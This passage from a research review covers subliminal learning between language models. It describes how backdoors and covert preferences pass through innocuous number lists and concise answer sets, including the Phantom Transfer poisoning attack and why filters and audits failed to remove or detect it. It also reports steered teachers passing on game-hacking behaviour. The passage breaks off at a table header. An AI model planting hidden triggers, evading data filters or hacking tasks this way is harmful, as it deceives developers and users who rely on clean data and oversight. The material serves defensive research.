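| Added the learned vector to an untrained model | The model showed the preference |

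This account may also explain why teacher and student need the same base. Adding a trait's vector to a model usually made it better at predicting the numbers it had written under the trait prompt. When Blank and colleagues added the corresponding vector to OLMo, a model from another developer, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. Students also learned random vectors from their teachers' numbers, but acquired no recognisable trait.

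Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found some support for the role of steering. They compared six ways of predicting how training on one teacher's data would change a student's preferences among 30 colours, cities, animals or trees. Steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector was among the best predictors, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Measures based on links between particular words and numbers did much worse. These correlations don't establish that the vector causes the transfer.

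Other results are harder to reconcile with the steering account. Blank and colleagues reported that the success of steering predicted which of 16 animal preferences would pass to a student, with a correlation of about 0.75. Both steering and transfer failed for four animals, including rabbits and frogs. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, passed on strong preferences for rabbits and frogs with the same Qwen model after adjusting the training settings. They ran each of these tests only once, but the results suggest that whether a trait transfers may depend as much on the training settings as on the trait itself.

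The strength of the teacher's preference may be a simpler predictor. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it explained 73.8% of the variation in how traits ranked by transfer when teacher and student were the same model. Adding a measure of steering ability raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. How well a factor predicts transfer doesn't settle whether it is part of the mechanism, but these results make the correlation that Blank and colleagues found weaker evidence than it first appears.

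Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree with Blank and colleagues more directly. They found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. They also found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer 2.7-fold in a Gemma model and 1.8-fold in a Llama model. If transfer relied mainly on well-organised concepts in the weights, we might expect noise to reduce it.

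Hadley and Gultepe suggest treating the teacher as a nearly random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. Only a student with the same network could recover the preference from that pattern. This would explain why the teacher and student need a shared base model, and why earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect.

The experiments that removed or added a vector are the strongest evidence on either side, because they tested the proposed cause by changing it. They make it likely that a vector accounts for much of the effect in Qwen models. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain all of the effect, and it may matter less in models such as Gemma, where they found much weaker transfer.

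### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most experiments on open models have used LoRA, which trains an add-on for each table of the model's weights. The add-on is the product of two thin tables, *BA*. Its rank, the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of this method.

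They found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while fine-tuning all the weights transferred neither. The system prompt also affected transfer. The table shows how often students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves when asked about animals. Each row uses the rank that worked best for that training prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

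| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In the last row, the student mentions wolves almost every time with the system prompt used in training, and 13% of the time with no system prompt. The prompt works a little like a trigger, although nobody planted it as one. A developer who tested the student without its usual system prompt could miss a very strong trait.

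Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA add-on on and off at different words of the input. For students trained with the Qwen prompt, keeping the add-on active only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and turning it off only at that word removed nearly all of the effect. For students trained with no system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting markers that surround every message.

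Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce, but fine-tuning all the weights also works with enough data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student using rank-1 LoRA named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the preference strongly. Full fine-tuning needed a million lists to transfer a preference for dogs.

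These results may overstate what happens in practice, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, which a developer has no reason to do. When the researchers instead chose the rates that gave the best predictions of new number lists, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, mainly at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

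The findings about system prompts are unaffected, since Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it is also unclear how much of this applies to the original GPT-4.1 experiments.

### How regularisation strengthens transfer

Regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data, for instance by penalising large changes to the weights. Developers use it partly to avoid unwanted side effects, but it can make a student more likely to pick up a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues found that a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 number lists named cats as its favourite animal about 80% of the time with a well-chosen penalty on its weights, and never did so without a penalty.

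A student with plenty of capacity and little data may memorise the individual lists. A student with less capacity would have to find a simpler change that fits all of them at once, and the teacher's preference may be such a change. More lists would have a similar effect, because each new list makes memorising harder.

Adding new lists strengthened the students' preference for cats more than repeating old ones did. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, high-rank students still had a weaker preference than students that had made two passes over 25,800 lists. The first group's ability to predict new lists stopped improving after the first few passes, but its preference for cats kept growing. A developer who tracked only prediction would have missed this.

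The amount of data may also explain conflicting results about optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Without one, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the training and obscured the weak signal from the trait. But Feng and colleagues found that a preference did pass with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, when they trained on 100,000 different lists. It didn't pass when they used 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

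How the teacher gets its trait also matters. Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) uses a steering vector instead of a prompt to give the teacher its trait. The students acquired the trait from 10,000 number lists even when all their weights were fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues replicated this result with three animals. Steered teachers may therefore pass on their traits more easily than prompted ones, and experiments with them could make an ordinary teacher look more dangerous than it is.

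That caution applies to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much of a teacher's bad behaviour reaches its student. The researchers steered two teachers at various strengths, trained students on harmless data from them, and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is the student's change in behaviour divided by the teacher's. At a ratio of 0.5, if steering made a teacher comply with 40 more of the requests, its student would comply with about 20 more.

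For Qwen2.5, the ratio rose gradually with the strength of steering and reached 0.61. Llama 2 had a sharp threshold, beyond which the ratios were 0.25 and 0.32. A mildly affected Llama 2 teacher might therefore seem safe to learn from, even though a somewhat more affected one would not be.

### When the student acquires a different trait

A student may acquire something related to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong measured how much training on each teacher's data raised the probability of each of the 30 possible answers in a category. In 75.3% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite still gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance, which shows a clear link to the teacher. Gains were also concentrated among similar traits, such as shades of the same colour.

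A student trained on data from a teacher that preferred vermilion was about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to name vermilion, about 500 times as likely to name scarlet and more than 50,000 times as likely to name red. Early in training, the probabilities of all four reds in the experiment rose by similar amounts, before red and scarlet increased more than the other two. Someone who asked the finished student only about vermilion would conclude that almost none of the teacher's preference had passed to it.

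The teacher's attitude to a subject may pass to students less reliably than the subject itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained students only on numbers and then examined how the students represented unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the representations had moved closer to the teacher's trait. For owls and the colour crimson, the researchers also compared teachers that loved, hated or merely thought about the subject, and the shift was similar for all three.

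The students' written answers did reflect the difference. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating one. But even the students of the crimson-hating teacher gave crimson a higher probability than the untrained model did. A tester who knows only that a teacher had an unusual attitude to some subject should therefore look for changes in both directions and look beyond the student's first choice.

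Favourite animals and colours are simple traits, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, and the best training settings may differ for more complex ones. Feng and colleagues found that preferences passed best at rank 1, but in the digit-recognition network, where the student must learn to distinguish ten classes, transfer was strongest at ranks of 8 to 64. They suggest that a very low rank strengthens transfer only if it leaves enough room to represent the trait. Ranks from 1 to 128 worked about equally well for a skill at counting letters, which Dubiński and colleagues had already shown could pass this way.

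## Whether hidden triggers pass this way, and between which models

A trait can pass through data that never mentions it, but it is less obvious that a backdoor could pass through data that never contains its trigger. The theorem about shared starting points gives some reason to expect this, because the theorem covers any small change to the teacher's weights. Training a model to respond to a trigger changes its weights, which may slightly shift its output even on prompts without the trigger.

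### A backdoor in lists of numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen3.5 model to answer in French when a question contained a female name, and in English otherwise. These teachers then continued lists of numbers. For each teacher, a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on about 90,000 of the lists. The students learned from the teachers' logits, but only for tokens that can appear in a list of numbers, so their training data contained no names, French text or probabilities for French words.

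| Question contains | Teachers answer in French | Students answer in French |
|---|---|---|
| A female name from the teachers' training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| A different female name | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| A female name in an unfamiliar sentence pattern | – | 17.3% |
| A male name or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The students learned the condition along with the behaviour. They connected French with female names in general, since they also responded to names that the teachers never trained on. Results for the names in the first row varied a lot between students (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%).

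Dubiński and colleagues also measured changes too small to alter an answer. For each question, they compared the log-probability of a French answer with that of an English one, and then calculated

gap = average of [log *P*(French) − log *P*(English)] with female names − the same average with male names

The average gap was 42.1 for the teachers and 12.0 for the students. A student with a gap of 12 still answers mostly in English. For example, if a model favours English by 15 units when the name is male, a gap of 12 means it still favours English by 3 units when the name is female, which makes the French answer about 20 times (e³) less likely than the English one. With a gap of 16, it would favour French. Models favour English more strongly on some questions than on others, so a gap of 12 switches only some answers to French.

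In some other runs, a gap appeared but the students never answered in French. A tester who counted only French answers would have missed the part of the backdoor these students had acquired. Nobody seems to have tested whether further training could turn such a gap into a working backdoor.

The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but this took far more data. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on 4.5 million lists of numbers without logits. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. For comparison, Alpaca has 52,000 examples, though its answers are longer than these lists. The student's teacher got its backdoor from a steering vector, and steered teachers may pass on traits more easily than others, so we can't use the difference between 17.0% and 23.5% to measure how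 much the logits helped.

### How much depends on the training settings

Many developers would have avoided this backdoor without trying. In the main experiment, LoRA could change only the attention layers, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't standard practice. When they let LoRA change the other layers as well, the backdoor almost disappeared.

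| LoRA settings for the student | French answers after a female name |
|---|---|
| Rank 8, attention layers only | 23.5% |
| Rank 1, all layers | 3.5% |
| Rank 8, all layers | at most 1.0% |
| Rank 32, all layers | below 1.0% |

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with one teacher and varied the LoRA rank, still changing only the attention layers. The backdoor passed best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well from rank 32 upwards. It didn't pass at all when they fine-tuned all the weights, whatever the learning rate. The fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities for the number lists as well as the LoRA students did, so a developer couldn't have told from the training loss which students had the backdoor.

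More data might change this result. Full fine-tuning needed a million lists to pass on a preference for dogs, but Feng and colleagues used only about 91,000 in the backdoor test. The backdoor was also still getting stronger in their LoRA students when training stopped.

Animal preferences had passed best at rank 1, so the higher ranks here fit the idea that a more complex trait needs more capacity. When Feng and colleagues reduced the teacher's LoRA add-on to its strongest direction, the teacher kept nearly all its French answers, but it needed about three directions to keep its full gap. They can't rule out that the best rank for the student depends on the rank of the teacher's add-on, which was 8.

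The choice of trigger may have helped the backdoor pass to the student. A language model already distinguishes female names from male ones, so the student only had to connect that distinction with French. A rare phrase doesn't match an existing distinction in this way, and it would also be much harder for a tester to find, whereas anyone who asked this student a few dozen questions about people would notice the French.

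### Skills that a steering vector only partly reproduces

A backdoor requires a student to respond differently to different inputs. The teacher with the steering vector answered in French only after female names, so one fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. Presumably the vector's effect depends on what else is in the question. So even if subliminal learning only teaches students a fixed steering vector, as Blank and colleagues propose for simple preferences, that doesn't rule out it passing on backdoors.

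Dubiński and colleagues looked for a limit to the steering account using a harder task. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed any text that contained digits, number words or words from the task. A student trained on the teacher's logits for the remaining text learned part of the function.

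They scored each model with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A single steering vector optimised directly on the task had the advantage of training on correct answers that the student never saw.

| Test inputs | Teacher | Student | Steering vector |
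|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in the teacher's training | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Values halfway between whole numbers | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Whole numbers written as words | 0.49 | 0.16 | −0.13 |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The student had apparently learned something more general than a single vector in one layer could reproduce.

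The student's results are modest. A simple linear formula scores 0.27 on all three kinds of input, and the student clearly beat that only on the first. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, and the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula. A student trained on sampled text instead of logits scored 0.00, although it did learn to reply with four numbers separated by commas, which the untrained model had done in only three of 3,000 attempts.

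Results were clearer for letter counting, where a student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, without logits, improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy. The best steering vector reached 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training, accuracy was 11.1% for the student and 0% for the steering vector.

Harmful behaviour in an agent can pass in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess program where hacking the game is the only way to win. Students trained only on its lists of numbers, with logits, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers steered with random vectors. The researchers planted no trigger, so this isn't a backdoor, but a tester who only chatted with the students might have missed it.

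### Rare triggers that hardly passed

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested rarer triggers, with less success. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained the trigger, which was a rare word, one of two five-digit numbers or a combination of common words. Each student was from the same family as its teacher and no larger. The students trained on either 3,000 lists of numbers or the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions.

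The table shows how often students refused when the trigger was present, averaged over all triggers and students. The teachers refused 99.6% of the time and the untrained models 2.2%.

| Training material | Sampled text | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Answers to ordinary questions | 1.3% | 31.0% |

None of these backdoors transferred through sampled text. This is consistent with the French experiment, where the student was trained on more than a thousand times as many lists before it first answered in French. The refusal experiment was too small to detect such a slow effect, and it used full fine-tuning, which also makes transfer harder.

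When students were trained on logits from answers to ordinary questions, the trigger that combined common words transferred best, and one Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time when it was present. The researchers had chosen words that were frequent in the distillation data, so the students saw parts of the trigger during training. This resembles the backdoor that De Muri and colleagues designed to survive distillation, and isn't a case of a trigger passing through unrelated data.

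The lists of numbers come closer to that. After training on logits from these lists, a Gemma student refused 35.0% of the time when a request contained one of the five-digit triggers, and 1.5% of the time without one. The 35.0% rate is higher than the average in the French experiment, but it is weaker evidence of subliminal transfer. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each point, which may have included words that begin a refusal. The digits of the trigger also occur throughout the lists. This was the highest of 16 results, most of which were below 11%.

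*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for bears largely through the probabilities the teacher gives to related words. The students learned from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point in text that didn't mention bears. Words related to bears were among those ten more than a hundred times as often for the teacher as for an untrained model. Most of the transfer disappeared when the researchers excluded animal names from the training. A developer who filters only the text may therefore leave visible signs of the trait in the logits.

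*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also tested whether broad knowledge passes from teacher to student. It trained one Qwen teacher on the practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. A smaller student trained on the teacher's number lists, without logits, scored 56.3%, against 47.4% for a student of a clean teacher. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, or about three questions. The ARC result supports the paper's view that broad properties pass more easily than triggers, but it ran most of these experiments only once.

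### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different bases. Dubiński and colleagues likewise failed to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of a clean teacher. Training Nemotron directly on counting questions raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

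Neither the theorem nor experiments that found no transfer between different bases can establish that a common base is necessary. The effect may have been too weak for the experiments to detect, and the theorem doesn't rule out transfer to students with other starting weights.

The most thorough test so far is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. It used Pythia, a series of small open models that developers have pretrained several times with different random starting weights or with the data in a different order, so the study could vary one kind of relationship between models at a time. It taught each teacher to prefer an animal, trained students on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists, and measured the probability that a student would name that animal as its favourite. Control students trained on lists from a model without the preference.

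The paper counts how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives gains only for students that passed this test, in percentage points above a matched control.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
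| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance can't explain the results for unrelated models. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control. When the researchers shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times, the count stayed at or below 586 in 95% of the shuffles. A preference can therefore pass through numbers between models that don't share a base.

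A shared base model still makes a large difference. The median gain is about 44 times as high for students of the same Pythia model as for students with different starting weights and data order. This understates the difference, because the median leaves out the 81% of unrelated students that didn't beat every control. However, a gain of just 0.8 points could more than double the starting probability, because the small Pythia models gave the tested animals probabilities of only 0.11% to 1.24% before training. The largest gain without a common base, 61.1 points, shows that an unfavourable combination of models and settings can still have a strong effect.

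A common base gave a smaller advantage in the larger OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 when they differed in both starting weights and pretraining data. Sharing only the random starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the data. The Pythia results may also overstate the transfer a developer would see, because the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that damaged the students' general language ability. The OLMo students had hardly any such damage.

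A test with larger chat models found a similar difference. Feng and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model that preferred cats to generate a million number lists, then trained a Qwen2.5 student and a Llama 3.1 student on them. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so a few per cent of the time, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but in smaller runs with two students of each kind, the Qwen and Llama students also differed in this way. A million lists is about 90 times as much data as the Nemotron student had, so the failure to pass letter counting between families may be weak evidence about what would happen with more data.

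Finished models made from the same base may remain similar enough for traits to transfer strongly between them. Blank and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning. Adding a trait's steering vector to either version made it better at predicting numbers that the other had written when prompted to show that trait. They didn't train a student from one version on the other's output, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that traits could still pass between models that two companies fine-tuned from the same base for different purposes.

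### Why transfer in one direction may not work in the other

A model can be good at passing on a preference and bad at acquiring one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* examined this with saved copies of Pythia from different points in pretraining. The researchers used each copy both as a teacher and as a student, and found that a simple product described most of the results:

transfer from *i* to *j* ≈ *s*(*i*) × *r*(*j*)

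Here *s*(*i*) measures how well copy *i* passes on a preference as a teacher, and *r*(*j*) measures how readily copy *j* acquires one as a student. These two terms, together with a correction for how close the two copies were in pretraining, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia results.

Suppose model A has *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, while model B has *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.8. Ignoring the correction, transfer is 0.72 from A to B, 0.06 from B to A, and 0.18 from A to a copy of A. Someone who tested A's data on a copy of A would find a weak effect and might wrongly conclude that the data were safe for B.

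In one real case of this kind, number lists from a teacher made from the Pythia checkpoint at step 85,000 of pretraining gave students made from later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave a student made from the teacher's own checkpoint. Developers who want to know whether a dataset passes on a trait should therefore test the dataset on the model they plan to train.

The differences were also large when students learned from logits. In these experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each word. The smallest Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them. Across several model series, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher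 made from its own base.

The students could see the teacher's probability for the word "bear", and a model can learn from that without a related base. The result therefore doesn't show that a common base is unimportant for logit distillation. In a version limited to the most likely tokens, the preference passed from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one, but almost none of it passed once the researchers excluded the names of animals. The signal in unrelated words seems to depend on how similar the models are.

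The signal in number lists also varied between models. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often but had no meaningful order. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% for OLMo students. Shuffling had mostly removed the effect in earlier studies of larger chat models, but it would be a poor way to clean a dataset for a model like Pythia.

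### Triggers between different base models

Only preferences have clearly transferred between model families through numbers, and nobody appears to have shown a trigger doing so. The nearest evidence comes from *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, whose smaller students belonged to their teacher's family but couldn't have had the same weights. After training on logits from number lists, the smaller Qwen student refused 6.5% to 8.5% of requests with a trigger and 3% to 3.5% without one. The smaller Gemma student refused 12.5% with one of the five-digit triggers and 3% without it.

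These differences are small, and the students saw probabilities for words as well as numbers. Models in one family may also be more alike than we would expect from their separate weights, since the developers of Qwen and Gemma have both used distillation to improve their smaller models. A similar result between Qwen and Gemma would be much more surprising.

To test whether a hidden trigger passes between model families, researchers could use the French backdoor and train two students on the same lists, one from the teacher's base model and one from a different family. They would need millions of lists, or logits for tokens that both models share. They should also measure the gap in log-probabilities, because the second student might acquire part of the backdoor without answering in French.

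A student with a different base model from its teacher's would probably acquire very little of a backdoor from data that carries no trace of it. Even with the same base, the backdoor needed favourable LoRA settings or millions of examples, and a simple preference that appeared in most of the Qwen students' answers appeared in only a few per cent of a Llama student's. Developers who change model families are at greater risk from data that carries some trace of the trigger or the behaviour, as in *Phantom Transfer* and De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor.

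## Published synthetic training sets as carriers

Developers download sets of ordinary questions and answers to fine-tune models, though hardly any would download lists of numbers for this purpose. Many other datasets include the popular question-and-answer sets. Whether such a set passes on a backdoor depends largely on how often the planted behaviour, or some trace of it, appears in answers to ordinary questions.

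### How often poisoned models write poisoned data

Liang and colleagues measured this with 15 backdoored versions of Llama 3, made with five established methods. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, give negative answers or refuse. In 13 of the 15, the backdoor worked more than 84% of the time. But at most 0.45% of any version's answers to ordinary questions contained the planted content, and five versions produced none. In a set the size of Alpaca, 0.45% would be about 230 answers. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so these answers would teach a student model little about when to misbehave. Models that had learned a false fact or a slanted opinion without a trigger included it in at most 1.1% of their answers.

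Liang and colleagues then changed how they poisoned the models' training data so that the planted content would also appear in answers to unrelated questions. The share of poisoned answers in the data these models generated rose to between 22% and 67% for the backdoors and as high as 88% for a biased recommendation, although only 2% of the models' own training data was poisoned.

The change often weakened the backdoor in the poisoned model itself. For example, the success rate of one backdoor for negative answers fell from 99.5% to 56.6%. Combining the ordinary and new kinds of poison avoided most of this loss. In a chain of five models, each trained on data from the one before, the new kind kept its effect throughout, while ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first model.

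A careful reader would notice the planted text in such data. One poisoned model wrote a playful monologue in the voice of vape smoke and inserted a statement that people believe Donald Trump is a bad person. In the backdoor versions, the planted text included both the triggered request and the response, so a developer who found it would also learn the trigger. Liang and colleagues tried a simple detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It caught 87% of the crudest poisoned examples and about 30% of those with smoother transitions, but it also flagged 14% of clean examples. The smoother text spread less well in two of three tests, where the share of poisoned answers fell from nearly 60% to 23% and 14%.

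An attacker who poisons an image generator may not face the same obstacle. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a generator that adds a trigger pattern whenever it draws one category of object. A developer who uses it to make training pictures for a classifier has to request every category, including that one, so ordinary prompts produce poisoned pictures. Similarly, if a language model always favours something, that preference may affect its answer to any question.

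### A preference hidden in short answers

Draganov and colleagues exploited this in an attack they call Phantom Transfer. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular target (Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin) and to answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts as briefly as possible. They used about a hundred search patterns per target to remove recognisable references, such as "sterling" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini, given a description of the attack, then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer with a trace of favourable sentiment. The remaining examples, such as a question about the capital of Spain answered with "Madrid" in one of the pro-Catholic sets, looked like data for teaching a model to be concise.

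The experiment used two teachers, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1, and trained four students from three developers on each teacher's data. Each student then answered 50 variants of a question such as which country was its favourite. As a control, the same teachers wrote equally brief answers without being told to love anything, and students trained on those answers named the target at most 2% of the time.

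The table shows how often the other students named it. Each cell gives the rate for data from the Gemma teacher, then from the GPT-4.1 teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 3 12B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 84%, 92% | 76%, 42% | 92%, 34% | 74%, 68% |
| Catholicism | 80%, 96% | 66%, 20% | 62%, 10% | 42%, 40% |
| United Kingdom | 44%, 90% | 46%, 62% | 34%, 10% | 10%, 28% |
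| Stalin | 16%, 2% | 65%, 0% | 18%, 0% | 2%, 2% |

Teacher and student don't need a common base for a preference to transfer, since OLMo learned to favour Reagan from both the GPT-4.1 and Gemma teachers. A common base may still help. After training on the GPT-4.1 teacher's data, GPT-4.1 itself named Reagan, Catholicism and the United Kingdom at least 90% of the time, while no other student exceeded 68%. The Gemma teacher's data shows no such pattern. The GPT-4.1 teacher passed on almost no preference for Stalin, perhaps because it refused the role, as Draganov and colleagues suggest.

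It would be hard to predict how well the attack will work on a given model, because results varied widely among three more students trained on 20,000 examples from the Gemma teacher. Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%, and Llama 3.1 8B named them 74% and 40% of the time. Students trained on clean data never named either.

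The attack's success also depends on the target. Draganov and colleagues made datasets favouring 30 public figures and trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on them. In the largest model, 11 of the 30 gained at least ten percentage points, compared with six in each of the smaller ones. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points in the largest model, while Al Capone and Pablo Picasso gained nothing in any of the three. Figures the models already preferred tended to gain more, so the attack may partly strengthen preferences the student already has. But there were many exceptions, including Richard Feynman, who gained two points at most even though the models preferred him to most of the others before training.

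These targets are all people, countries or beliefs, and liking them does no obvious harm. Draganov and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 8B to make claims about itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples, it said it was conscious 56% of the time, compared with 16% after clean training, and claimed to be smarter than other models or people 100% of the time, compared with 10%. The researchers did not test whether such data could make an agent take a harmful action.

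### Why cleaning the data failed

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven treatments of the data before training, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The table gives the average rate at which students named the target after each of the six most widely tested treatments. Each average covers four targets and four students trained on data from the Gemma teacher. Without any treatment, the average was 51%.

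| Treatment of the data | Students naming the target |
|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth | 56% |
| Remove examples with suspiciously frequent words | 52% |
| The same, using a clean version of the dataset for comparison | 53% |
| Have a model identify suspicious themes and remove matching examples | 53% |
| Tell the model the target and how the attack works, then have it remove examples | 48% |
| Have a model reword every answer | 36% |

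Removing examples at random is unlikely to strengthen an attack, so differences of about five points are probably due to chance. Only rewording clearly helped, and it still left an average rate far above the controls' 2%.

The filters look for examples that stand out, but none flagged more than 6% of any poisoned dataset, and they flagged about as much of a clean one. The filtering model did catch every poisoned example in a dataset with an ordinary backdoor, where the trigger was an odd made-up word. In Phantom Transfer, the preference seems to be spread thinly over many answers, so removing the most suspicious few per cent leaves most of it in place.

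Rewording changes every answer but keeps much of its content. One answer in the pro-British data listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party, and the rewording model changed this to "trash bags" but kept the same choice of items. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate certain wordings and framings with the target, and that different models learn similar associations. That would explain why the preference can pass between model families, but the researchers haven't identified which features of the text are responsible. When they used steering vectors instead of instructions to give a teacher the preference, the students mostly acquired less of it, even though the teacher's unfiltered answers expressed it openly. So the preference may pass through something other than the steering vectors that explain much of subliminal learning in Qwen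 models.

They tested the five remaining defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of these looked for unusual clusters or outliers among the examples, and students still named the targets 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a small model trained to recognise poisoned examples from these same attacks. It stopped the preference for Stalin completely, but the other three targets still scored 34% to 56%. This defence had an advantage in the test, because a real defender wouldn't have labelled examples of the attack to train on.

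All these defences keep at least some of the teacher's answers, either verbatim or reworded. Having a trusted model write new answers to the questions would probably remove the preference, but Draganov and colleagues didn't test this.

A developer might reject some of the poisoned datasets for other reasons. Students trained on them gave answers of about 30 characters on average, which would suit few products. Data from the Gemma teacher also damaged general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 23% to 36% after training on poisoned data and 56% after training on clean data. The loss was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher.

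### A version with a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also made a dataset meant to make models prefer Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. They trained the original four students on it and asked them about their favourite religion, sometimes "in the context of" another subject. All four named Catholicism more often when the subject was Reagan or the United States than when it was robotics or jazz, or when no subject was given. Reagan had a stronger effect than the United States. The backdoor also survived rewording of the answers and filtering by a model that knew about the attack.

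This comes close to a common backdoor spread by a dataset, since a single set of ordinary-looking answers made models from three developers respond to the same trigger. The backdoor is not very precise, because a mention of the United States also had some effect. It also worked much less well when the two subjects were reversed, so that Catholicism should trigger a preference for Reagan.

They then tried to detect the preferences in the finished models. In the most successful audit, they asked each model four questions, including what its favourite thing was and who it was loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged a problem.

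| Audited model | Constant preference for Reagan | Preference for Catholicism triggered by Reagan |
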